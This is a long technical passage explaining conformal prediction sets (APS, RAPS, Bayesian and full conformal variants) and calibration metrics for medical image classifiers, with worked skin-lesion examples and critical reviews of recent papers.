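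Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to avoid this. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) start from an imaginary classifier that knows the true probabilities and returns the 90% credible set, adding diagnoses from most to least likely until their probabilities total at least 90%. The APS score of a diagnosis is its probability plus those of all the likelier diagnoses, so melanoma scores 0.62 + 0.27 = 0.89 for the lesion above. The calibration set then determines what total is needed for 90% coverage, which might be 97% for an overconfident network.

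The full version of APS subtracts a random part of the diagnosis's own probability from the running total. Without this, the total jumps from one diagnosis to the next and the sets include the true diagnosis more often than they need to. In the example of easy and hard lesions, randomised APS covers 90% of each group. Hard lesions get two or three diagnoses with equal chance. Easy lesions usually get one diagnosis, but about 8% get none. The average set grows from 1 diagnosis to 1.23.

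Real networks don't supply the true probabilities, so APS only approximates equal coverage for easy and hard images. Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for every individual image. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when images vary continuously, a method with this guarantee for every possible population would have to include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time, whatever the image showed.

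APS also has trouble with long lists. Networks estimate small probabilities poorly, so the order of the unlikely labels is mostly chance. If the true label is often somewhere in that tail, APS has to include much of the tail to reach its target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, therefore added a penalty for labels far down the list. Their method, regularised APS (RAPS), gives the $k$-th most probable label the score

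$$s(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} p_{(j)} + u\,p_{(k)} + \lambda \max(0,\, k - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest softmax probability and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty $\lambda$ applies once for each rank beyond $k_{\text{reg}}$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives APS. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 labels, APS sets from one network averaged 19 labels at a 90% coverage target, and RAPS sets averaged two.

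The table gives the scores for the example lesion, with $u = 1$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $k_{\text{reg}} = 1$. Each method needs its own threshold, computed from calibration scores of the same type.

| Diagnosis | Softmax probability | Threshold score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 62% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Melanoma | 27% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Benign keratosis | 8% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.07 |

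Skin classifiers with seven or eight diagnoses have few unlikely classes, so the penalty has fewer to remove from the prediction sets than on ImageNet. The penalty could matter more for the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k. Researchers can also apply any of these scores to a Bayesian network's averaged probabilities.

### How a set can be empty

A prediction set can be empty. With the threshold score, this happens when even the most probable diagnosis falls below the cutoff. Empty sets are common when the network is more accurate than the target coverage requires. If a network is right on 97% of lesions and the target is 90%, listing only the top diagnosis would cover 97%. Calibration therefore sets the cutoff high enough to leave some sets empty, starting with the lesions on which the network is least confident.

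APS without the random term can do the reverse. If the threshold is 0.95 and the network gives naevus a probability of 98%, naevus and every other diagnosis score above the threshold, so the set is empty even though the network is very confident. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by also including the diagnosis that brings the running total of probabilities to or past the threshold.

An empty set always counts as a miss, which the guarantee allows for within the tolerated 10%. It does not mean that the lesion has none of the listed diagnoses. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* offers two fixes. The quick one adds an ordinary classifier's prediction to each empty set. The other gradually relaxes the cutoffs until no set is empty, which can reveal that some of the affected images are ambiguous between several labels. Both fixes only add labels, so they cannot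 reduce coverage.

### Two score designs from 2026

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, 2026) changes how the RAPS penalty is chosen. Engineers often pick the penalty that gives the smallest average set. On small CT images of 11 abdominal organs, choosing it that way produced sets with more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 test images, and six of those ten sets contained the right organ. Overall coverage was still 93.2%, above the 90% target, because the network's top answer was right that often.

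Their alternative, published in May, groups the images by set size and picks the penalty that brings the worst group's coverage closest to the target. It picks the penalty on separate tuning images, so the calibration set stays valid. Coverage rose to 95.7% overall and was at least 94% in every group. The average set size was 1.09, with 1,244 images now given more than one label. On colon tissue, coverage was 95.0% overall but 88.1% in the worst group, with an average set size of 1.12.

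However, in every variation that Octadion and colleagues tested on the CT images, their rule selected a penalty of zero, which made the method the same as APS. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing a penalty that was harmful with a short list of labels. Their comparison does not include plain APS as a separate method, and the 60% coverage that motivated the work comes from only ten images.

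In September, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) changed the score itself in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*. They multiply each probability in the APS total by a weight that grows with the gaps between probabilities and with the entropy of the whole prediction. They then use the resulting sets to revise the network's single answer. If the top answer is an in-between category, such as "unknown" for skin lesions, and the set contains other labels, the program switches to the most probable of those. For example, the network gave one lesion a 42% probability of "unknown" and 33% of melanoma, and the program correctly changed the answer to melanoma.

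On 7,581 skin images, the revision raised accuracy from 85.8% to 87.2% and the share of melanomas recognised from 66.0% to 68.3%. Accuracy on the unknown category fell from 94.2% to 92.0%. Much of the gain came from the switching rule, since the same rule with RAPS sets reached 87.1% accuracy, although it recognised only 67.0% of melanomas. All the unknown images came from ISIC 2020 and the rest from ISIC 2019, so the network may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart.

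The new score helped more on photographs of mouth lesions, where the test set had 84 cancers. With four possible labels, the program recognised 79.8% of the cancers, compared with 75.0% using RAPS sets, a difference of four images.

These adaptive sets have no coverage guarantee. During calibration, the weights depend on the gap between each probability and that of the true label. For a new image the true label is unknown, so the program uses the gaps between neighbouring labels instead. The rank argument no longer applies because the calibration scores and the new score are different quantities. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the ordinary threshold sets for formal coverage.

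### A clinic calibrates only once

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both new patients and calibration sets. A clinic would normally collect one calibration set, compute one threshold and use it for every patient. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that if this set is small, the clinic can infer little about its own coverage from the guarantee. If 100 clinics each calibrated on their own ten images, average coverage across the clinics would be about 91%, but some could be far below that for as long as they kept their threshold.

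The spread can be calculated exactly if the images are independent and the scores have no ties. Replace each score by the share of the patient population whose true diagnosis scores no higher. The replaced calibration scores are then spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the value at the threshold is the coverage the clinic will get. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution, so

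$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same formula. The average coverage is $k/(n+1)$, as in the rank argument. When $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, the variance of the coverage is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many calibration images.

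With ten images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten uniform numbers are below 0.85, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. The probability is also about 20% for the 19 images of the worked example, because the threshold is then the second-largest score and average coverage is 90% instead of 91%.

| Calibration images | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
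|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Under 0.001% |

Kladny and colleagues measured how much coverage varies between calibration sets, using microscope images of colon tissue. They trained a network on 10,000 images to distinguish nine tissue types, calibrated it repeatedly on small separate sets, and measured the coverage of each calibration on further images. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With 50 images the coverages were closer together, but some still fell below 85%. With 200 images none did, and the formula gives a 1.5% chance of coverage that low.

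The experiment confirms the theory, and the objection is to how people use it. Papers often promote conformal prediction as valid for a calibration set of any size. This is true of coverage averaged over possible calibration sets, but it could lead a clinic to settle for ten images. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

A clinic with fewer images can use a stricter threshold. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates shows how to choose one so that coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability. With 200 images, taking the 186th smallest score instead of the 181st gives a 90% chance that coverage is at least 90%, but it makes the sets longer. With ten images, even the largest score leaves a 35% chance that coverage is below 90%, so the clinic could get the same assurance only by listing every diagnosis. Avoiding that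 requires at least 22 images.

Full conformal prediction avoids dividing the data by using every labelled image for both training and calibration, but it must retrain the network for each possible diagnosis of each new patient. Romano and colleagues also adapted two methods that need less computation. These are based on cross-validation, so each image gets its score from a network that did not train on it. They guarantee only roughly 80% coverage for a 90% target, although coverage in Romano and colleagues' experiments was usually close to the target or above it.

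The Beta formula also assumes that the calibration images are independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that dependence between calibration cases or a shift in the test data changes the distribution of coverage. Ten photographs of three lesions, or ten patches from one slide, can therefore give a less reliable threshold than ten images of different patients.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using the expected spread in coverage to check reported results, and two results from the 2026 papers fail this check. With the threshold score, Octadion and colleagues found coverage of only 80.5% on the CT images, with 18% of the sets empty. Even with 500 calibration images, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points, so chance cannot explain a shortfall of 9.5 points from the 90% target. Octadion and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the score, but the guarantee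 covers that score too, so a likelier cause is that the test images were harder than the calibration images.

By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues' threshold sets overcovered, reaching 89.9% of the skin images against a target of 80%, after calibration on 3,790 images. The expected standard deviation of coverage is under one percentage point, so either the calibration and test images differed in distribution or the program did not build the sets as the paper describes.

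## How are Bayesian estimates and conformal sets combined?

Split conformal prediction works with any score that is fixed before calibration, including one computed from a Bayesian network. The easiest way to combine the two is therefore to average the softmax probabilities of several sampled networks and run the usual conformal algorithm on the averages. Others build the networks' disagreement into the score, need no calibration set, or treat the coverage guarantee as a Bayesian probability.

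### Averaged probabilities in the conformal score

The score of diagnosis $y$ for image $x$ is

$$s(x,y) = 1 - \bar p(y \mid x),$$

where $\bar p(y \mid x)$ is the average softmax probability over $S$ sampled networks. The prediction set contains every diagnosis whose averaged probability is at least $1-\hat q$, where the threshold $\hat q$ comes from the calibration set as usual. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this recipe in their tutorial, and Kaushik and Kaushik (2026), in *CutisAI*, apply it to dermoscopic images. Kaushik and Kaushik's formula takes the plain $1-\alpha$ quantile of the calibration scores and leaves out the correction for the new case. With 100 calibration images and a 95% target, that gives the 95th smallest score instead of the 96th, so average coverage is 94.1%, slightly below the target.

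Suppose an ordinary network assigns a lesion probabilities of 94% for naevus, 3% for melanoma and 3% for benign keratosis. Three networks sampled from a posterior give melanoma 3%, 40% and 55%, and their average probabilities are 61% for naevus, 33% for melanoma and 6% for benign keratosis. Averaging lowers melanoma's score, which is one minus its probability, from 0.97 to 0.67. Whether melanoma enters the set still depends on the threshold, which must also be calculated from averaged probabilities. The table shows the highest scores of the true diagnoses in an invented calibration set of 19 images, sorted separately for each method.

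| Position among the 19 scores | Single network | Average of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 15th | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 16th (threshold for 80% coverage) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 17th | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 18th (threshold for 90% coverage) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 19th | 0.98 | 0.83 |

For 90% coverage, the single network's set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%, so it contains only naevus. With the averaged probabilities, the cutoff is 25%, so the set contains naevus and melanoma.

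Keeping the single network's threshold of 0.90 for the 90% target would cover all 19 calibration images and make the sets larger than necessary. Keeping its threshold of 0.40 for the 80% target would cover only 14 of them, or 74%. Averaging makes the probabilities less extreme, which lowers some scores and raises others, and we can't tell which effect matters at the threshold without recalibrating.

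### A credible set with a calibrated cutoff

Researchers can also use the calibration set to choose the cutoff of a credible set, as in APS, but with averaged probabilities instead of a single network's. In an example from *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Karimi and Samavi, 2023), sets holding 85% of the estimated probability cover 90% of the calibration images, so 85% becomes the cutoff for a 90% target.

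A diagnosis enters a credible set if the diagnoses ranked above it have not yet reached the cutoff. Their total can therefore serve as its conformal score:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r(y)-1} \bar p_{(j)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the rank of diagnosis $y$ and $\bar p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest averaged probability. This is the APS score without the diagnosis's own probability. For the lesion above, naevus scores 0, melanoma 0.61 and benign keratosis 0.94. The 95% credible set contains all three, while a calibrated cutoff of 85% leaves out benign keratosis.

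The top diagnosis always scores 0, so these sets are never empty. The drawback is that coverage exceeds the target whenever the network's first choice is right more often than the target rate.

### Which part supplies the guarantee

In both combinations, the coverage guarantee comes entirely from the conformal step. The proof is based on the rank of the new patient's score among the calibration scores, and it requires only exchangeability and a score function fixed beforehand. The guarantee doesn't depend on the prior, the likelihood or the quality of the posterior approximation.

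Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, make the same argument and illustrate it with a simulation. They used 20 earlier counts to predict how many of 20 trials would succeed, and repeated this 1,000 times with a 90% target. With a neutral prior, ordinary Bayesian intervals did about as well as conformal ones. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the Bayesian intervals missed the target, while the conformal intervals stayed above it but became wider. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior agreed with the true success rate.

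Bayesian estimates can change how large the sets are and which patients get the large ones, but only if they change the order of the scores. For example, replacing $1-\bar p$ with $-\log \bar p$ gives exactly the same sets after recalibration, because both scores rank every pair of image and diagnosis in the same order.

Average coverage also stays near the target however the order changes, so any gain in coverage for some patients is offset by a loss for others. In the table above, each threshold for 90% coverage covers 18 of the 19 calibration images, but the missed image may differ between thresholds. Averaging could raise coverage for melanoma and lower it for naevus, or the reverse. Good overall coverage is therefore not evidence of a good posterior, and poor coverage points to a broken assumption or a programming error rather than a bad prior.

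Deliu and Liseo cite a theorem by the statistician Peter Hoff that supports using the posterior predictive as the score. The theorem covers full conformal prediction, the version that retrains the model for each possible answer. Among methods with at least the same coverage, a version of this score gives the smallest expected sets, averaged over possible situations weighted by their prior probability. An image classifier's prior is usually chosen for convenience, so that average may be a poor guide to set sizes for real patients. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the sets are smaller than a single network's.

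### Letting disagreement change the set

A conformal score can also include the networks' disagreement. One simple version is

$$s_\gamma(x,y) = 1 - \bar p(y \mid x) - \gamma I(x),$$

where $I(x)$ is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the weights, and $\gamma$ is a positive number chosen in advance. Entropy could take the place of $I(x)$. A diagnosis enters the set if $1-\bar p(y \mid x) \le \hat q + \gamma I(x)$, so changing the score in this way is the same as giving each image its own threshold.

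Of the two lesions with an average melanoma probability of 60%, the networks agreed on lesion A (mutual information 0.001) and disagreed on lesion B (0.449). Without the extra term, both lesions always get the same set. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a recalibrated threshold of 0.50, the set for lesion A contains only melanoma, because naevus scores 0.60, which is above the threshold. For lesion B, naevus scores 0.38, so the set contains both melanoma and naevus.

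This result is odd if the averaged probabilities are right, because each lesion then has a 40% chance of being a naevus. The adjustment helps only if the averages are less reliable where the networks disagree. That is plausible for unfamiliar lesions, but an engineer should check it on labelled images before relying on the adjustment.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) uses a score with a similar effect. It weights each sampled network by the probability that network gives to the diagnosis in question, then takes the negative logarithm of the weighted average. The weighted average works out as

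$$\frac{\sum_s p_s^2}{\sum_s p_s} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}{\bar p},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability from network $s$. Disagreement therefore makes every disputed diagnosis look more plausible. For lesion B, melanoma rises from 60% to 82% and naevus from 40% to 73%. These figures sum to more than 100%, which doesn't matter for a conformal score.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) fits a second Bayesian model, this time of how the conformal scores vary with the input. The new score is the old one's percentile, averaged over that model's posterior:

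$$s'(x,y) = \int F\big(s(x,y) \mid x, \theta\big)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution of scores for inputs like $x$, with unknown parameters $\theta$. Suppose a diagnosis scores 0.80. For a common type of lesion, the model may put this score at the 96th percentile. For a rare type, the 96th and 70th percentiles may be equally plausible given the data, and they average to the 83rd. If the set includes diagnoses up to the 90th percentile, it includes this one only for the rare type.

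A related method needs less computation because it uses a single pass through one network. In *An Uncertainty Quantification Method Based on Evidence theory and Conformal Prediction*, Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues replace softmax with a function that gives each label $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k$. With $K$ labels, the probability of label $k$ is $(e_k+1)/(K+\sum_j e_j)$. If a network with seven diagnoses assigns 60 units of evidence to naevus, 30 to melanoma and none to the others, the probabilities of naevus and melanoma are 63% and 32%. With a tenth of that evidence, they fall to 44% and 25%.

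Hoblos and colleagues use one minus this probability as the score, so less evidence worsens the score of every leading diagnosis and can leave the set empty. On handwritten digits, one of their networks returned empty sets for 0.23% of ordinary test images and 27.8% of very noisy ones. They interpret an empty set as "I don't know". An empty set could be a useful warning, but it gives a doctor no diagnoses to consider, whereas subtracting disagreement from the score makes the set larger.

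### Conformal Bayes without a calibration set

Full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set, has a Bayesian version. For each possible diagnosis $y$ of a new image $x$, it adds the pair $(x,y)$ to the $n$ labelled cases, recomputes the posterior and calculates the probability $\sigma_i$ that the updated model gives to the label of case $i$. The new case is number $n+1$. The diagnosis stays in the set if

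$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \mathbf{1}\{\sigma_i \le \sigma_{n+1}\} > \alpha,$$

that is, if the proposed label does not fit markedly worse than the known ones. Seven diagnoses would require seven new posteriors for every patient.

Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, found a way to avoid this. By Bayes' rule, adding one case multiplies the posterior probability of the weights $w$ by $p(y \mid x, w)$. The networks already sampled can therefore serve again with new importance weights:

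$$\sigma_i \approx \sum_{s=1}^{S} v_s\, p(y_i \mid x_i, w_s), \qquad v_s = \frac{p(y \mid x, w_s)}{\sum_r p(y \mid x, w_r)}.$$

In the worked example, testing the label "melanoma" would give the three networks importance weights of 3%, 41% and 56% instead of a third each.

Fong and Holmes tested the method on 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements per patient to predict how far the disease would progress. The target was 80% coverage. With a reasonable prior, both the Bayesian and the conformal Bayesian intervals covered about 81%. With a prior that made the model underestimate the noise, Bayesian coverage fell to 56%, while conformal Bayesian coverage stayed at 81%. The conformal step took less than a second, compared with about 27 seconds to draw the 8,000 posterior samples.

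Fong and Holmes also classified 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from measurements of cell nuclei. The Bayesian sets contained the true label 99% of the time, far above the 80% target, and the conformal version lowered this to 81%, which they count as a correction. But the conformal sets contained an average of 0.81 labels, so at least 19% of them were empty, while the Bayesian sets averaged only 1.06. A doctor would surely prefer the Bayesian sets, and a higher target would have been a better remedy for this classifier.

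The method can also calibrate within groups, such as hospitals. In a simulation with five groups whose noise differed, Bayesian intervals had 83% coverage overall, but coverage within each group ranged from 52% to 100%. With conformal Bayesian intervals, it ranged from 79% to 84%.

However, importance weighting only approximates refitting the model, and Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) note in *Approximating full conformal prediction* that it has no coverage guarantee of its own. In their simulations with 100 training cases, coverage was near the 90% target with 20 input variables but fell far below it as the number of variables approached 100. With that many variables, a model fits its training cases too closely, and reweighting old samples does not make it fit the new case equally well. Deep image classifiers have far more weights than training images, so they are likely to have the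 same problem.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues repair the method by comparing the new case with each training case. Each time, they leave that training case out of the posterior and then add both cases by importance weighting, so that both are treated the same way. The repaired method guarantees at least $1-2\alpha$ coverage, or 80% for a 90% target, and in the simulations coverage stayed close to 90%. In general, the method multiplies the computation by the number of training cases, although they describe a shortcut for Bayesian models.

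Fong and Holmes also assume a sampler that would draw from the exact posterior if it ran long enough. They suggest a further correction for variational approximations but do not test it. For now, the method suits small statistical models better than large image networks.

### The guarantee as a Bayesian probability

Bayesian reasoning can also apply to the conformal threshold, without a posterior over the network's weights. This aims to close the gap between average coverage and the coverage a single clinic gets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports an ImageNet experiment in which coverage averaged 90.1% over 1,000 trials, but only 54.7% of the trials reached 90%.

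Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, ask how likely the clinic's own error rate is to exceed the tolerated level, given the calibration data it has. Quadrature means estimating an integral from a few points, and here the integral is the average loss over future patients. They sort the losses on the calibration images, $\ell_{(1)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$, and add the worst possible loss as $\ell_{(n+1)}$. The expected loss on future patients is then at most

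$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\, \ell_{(i)}, \qquad (U_1, \dots, U_{n+1}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1).$$

The random weights $U_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and each represents the unknown share of future patients whose losses fall between two neighbouring calibration losses. The resulting bound holds for every prior over loss distributions that is consistent with the data, so users don't have to choose one.

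For prediction sets, the loss is 1 if the set misses the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, the mean of $L^+$ is $1-k/(n+1)$. Requiring this mean to be at most $\alpha$ gives the ordinary conformal threshold. Snell and Griffiths propose a stricter rule, under which $L^+$ must be at most $\alpha$ with 95% probability.

With this loss, $1-L^+$ follows the same Beta distribution as coverage across calibration sets, so the Bayesian rule picks the same threshold as the textbook rule for small calibration sets. With 200 images and a 90% target, both take the 188th smallest score for 95% assurance. In the textbook, the 95% is the share of hypothetical calibration sets that would meet the 90% target, while Snell and Griffiths treat it as a probability about the clinic's actual set.

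The Bayesian version is more useful when some errors are worse than others. Snell and Griffiths tested it on photographs containing several objects, where the loss was the share of objects missing from the predicted list. They drew 1,000 calibration photographs at random, 10,000 times. The usual rule, which controls the average loss, exceeded the target loss in 43.8% of the draws, compared with 5.1% for theirs. Their lists were only slightly longer, averaging 3.04 objects instead of 2.93. An older method with a similar aim never exceeded the target, but its lists averaged 3.57 objects. The Bayesian guarantee requires independent cases from the same distribution as future ones, and a known upper limit on the loss.

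### What breaks the guarantee

The split conformal guarantee holds even with a bad prior, a crude posterior or very few sampled networks. It fails if the calibration images are also used to build the score. Fitting the posterior to those images tends to make the threshold too low, and so does using them to choose the dropout rate, the width of the prior or the stopping point.

Tuning an adjustment such as $\gamma$, or fitting a second model to the conformal scores, also requires data separate from the images that set the final threshold. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) tune the weight of a cost penalty added to the APS total. They compute a trial threshold for each weight on one part of the data, compare the resulting sets on a second part, and recompute the threshold for the chosen weight on a third. If engineers later update the posterior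 with new patients, the score changes and they need a new threshold, computed from images that were not used to fit the updated posterior.

Calibration images and new images must also go through the same sampling procedure, though the scores can be random. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that their method stays valid whether all cases share one random seed or each score gets an independent one. For split conformal prediction, an engineer can likewise use one fixed group of networks for all images or draw new networks for each image.

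Averaging three networks during calibration but running only one on each patient to save time would be wrong. In the worked example, the threshold for averaged scores was 0.75. A single network picked at random from the three would give melanoma a score of 0.97 a third of the time, which is above the threshold, so melanoma would be left out of the prediction set. Switching dropout off after calibration causes a similar mismatch. So does calibrating with one group of five networks and using a different five for every patient, though the error should be small if averages over five networks vary little. The program can run extra passes on difficult images if it selects difficult calibration images by the same rule.

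Full conformal methods must also treat the new case in the same way as the $n$ labelled cases. Fong and Holmes warn that choosing a setting, such as the width of the prior, from the labelled cases alone violates this requirement and invalidates the coverage guarantee. They avoid the problem by putting a prior on the setting too and inferring it along with the other parameters.

### When the extra computation is worth paying for

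Angelopoulos and colleagues note that split conformal prediction works with essentially any classifier, whereas a Bayesian neural network needs changes to its training and computation. A clinic that only wants 90% average coverage can get it by applying conformal prediction to a single network. Using extra networks for Bayesian estimates is worthwhile if it makes the sets smaller at the same coverage, or makes them miss dangerous diagnoses less often.

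It is fairly easy to test whether a deep ensemble improves on a single network, because each member of the ensemble is itself a single network. An engineer can calibrate one member and the whole ensemble on the same images, then compare set sizes and melanoma coverage on separate test images. If the results are about the same, the single network is enough. If the ensemble does better, the clinic can weigh the gain against having to train five networks and run all five on each image.

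Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train, but according to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), it is generally considered worse than ensembles and Laplace methods on measures of calibration. Their calibration advantage may not carry over fully to prediction sets. If a network is overconfident to a similar degree on all images, the conformal threshold corrects for much of the overconfidence. The threshold can't correct a poor ranking of diagnoses and images, so better sampling has to help by improving that ranking.

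A posterior is most worth using when training images are few and plausible networks disagree about many patients, or when the clinic wants a measure of disagreement anyway to decide which cases to refer. Averaging more networks does not make up for a small calibration set, because coverage still varies just as much from one calibration set to another. If that variation is the main worry, the money is better spent on labelling more images.

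## What do the calibration checks measure, and what do they miss?

To find out whether an ensemble or a posterior was worth the extra computation, an engineer has to measure the quality of the probabilities and prediction sets. Papers usually report expected calibration error for probabilities and coverage for sets, but a classifier can do well on both and still be of no use to a doctor.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

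A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top diagnosis. Checking it requires many cases, so researchers sort test images into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean the network is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure, and according to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) it is still the one that papers usually report. With $n_b$ of the $n$ images in bin $b$,

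$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

Suppose 100 test images fall into two bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 (overconfident) |
| 40 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 (underconfident) |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

The ECE depends on the bins. If all 100 images shared one bin, the mean confidence would be 0.85 and the accuracy 0.84, so the same network would have an ECE of 0.01. The overconfidence on one group and the underconfidence on the other would nearly cancel. Such cancellation can happen inside any bin, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that a low binned error is a weaker property than true calibration.

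Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but they hold fewer images, which raises the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated network is 80% confident on each of 20 images, it should get 16 right, but by chance it will often get 14 or 18, and the ECE counts a gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction as an error. The average gap is about seven percentage points for 20 images and 0.7 for 2,000. *A Ranking Approach* proves a similar bias for a squared version of the ECE and finds that it becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

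Researchers can check how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. They assume the model's stated confidences are correct, repeatedly simulate right and wrong answers with those probabilities, and compute the ECE each time. If the measured ECE falls among the simulated values, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes resampling methods of this kind, along with 82 metrics.

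The ECE weights each bin by its size, so a large group of easy cases can outweigh a small group of hard ones. The problem is extreme when a network outlines organs or tumours in a scan, because each point counts as a case and most points are background. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) therefore weights all bins equally. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests reporting the largest gap in any bin for applications where a big error would be dangerous. Both are noisier than the ECE because they give more influence to bins with few cases.

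### Calibration for each diagnosis

The usual ECE ignores every probability except the highest, so it can miss errors in the melanoma probability, which a doctor most needs when deciding whether to remove a lesion. Suppose a network gives each lesion in a group an 80% probability of naevus, 15% of benign keratosis and 5% of melanoma. If 80% of the lesions are naevi, the ECE is zero, even if all the rest are melanomas and the true melanoma risk is 20%.

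Class-wise calibration checks each diagnosis separately. For melanoma, researchers sort all the images by their melanoma probability, whatever the top diagnosis, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of melanomas there. Averaging over $K$ diagnoses gives

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_b \frac{n_{b,k}}{n}\,\left|\text{freq}_{b,k} - \text{conf}_{b,k}\right|.$$

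Lane also notes a stricter definition, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. With seven diagnoses, there are so many possible combinations of probabilities that few test sets would be large enough to check this directly.

Even the class-wise version barely penalizes poor predictions for rare diagnoses. Dermatofibromas make up 1.1% of HAM10000, so a network that gave every lesion a 0% chance of dermatofibroma would have an error of only 1.1 points for that class. That error would add less than 0.2 points to the average over the seven classes.

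Some researchers try to expose such failures by computing the ECE only among patients who have the condition. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, did this for 25 conditions in intensive care, using health records, chest X-rays or both. The average ECE was between 1.4% and 9.4%, depending on the model, but between 49% and 60% among patients who had the condition. They concluded that the models were severely miscalibrated for these patients.

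However, a perfectly calibrated model can also score badly on this measure. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 7% risk, its probabilities are correct, but the gap is 93 points among patients who have the condition and 7 points among the others. For one condition, the model using only health records had gaps of 92 and 7 points and an ordinary ECE of 0.6%, which is nearly the pattern of a model that can't tell the patients apart. The high figures are a warning about rare conditions, but they seem to reflect poor discrimination more than wrong probabilities.

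### The Brier score and log loss

Two other measures take account of both calibration and discrimination, and neither needs bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ shows diagnosis $k$ and 0 otherwise. A lesion with 60% for naevus, 30% for melanoma and 10% for benign keratosis adds 0.26 to the sum if it is a naevus and 0.86 if it is a melanoma. Lane divides the score by the number of diagnoses, as many papers now do. On a list of eight, 0.26 would become 0.03, so readers should check the formula before comparing two papers.

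Log loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the true diagnosis, which training also minimises. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 4.6 for a case where the true diagnosis was given a probability of 1%, and 9.2 where it was given 0.01%. A single case at 0% makes the whole score infinite.

Wrong labels can distort log loss. Suppose a network gives the recorded label a probability of 99% on each of 99 images and 0.01% on one mislabelled image. That image accounts for about 90% of the total loss, although the network was right about it. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) found label errors and near-duplicates in six skin image collections used for testing.

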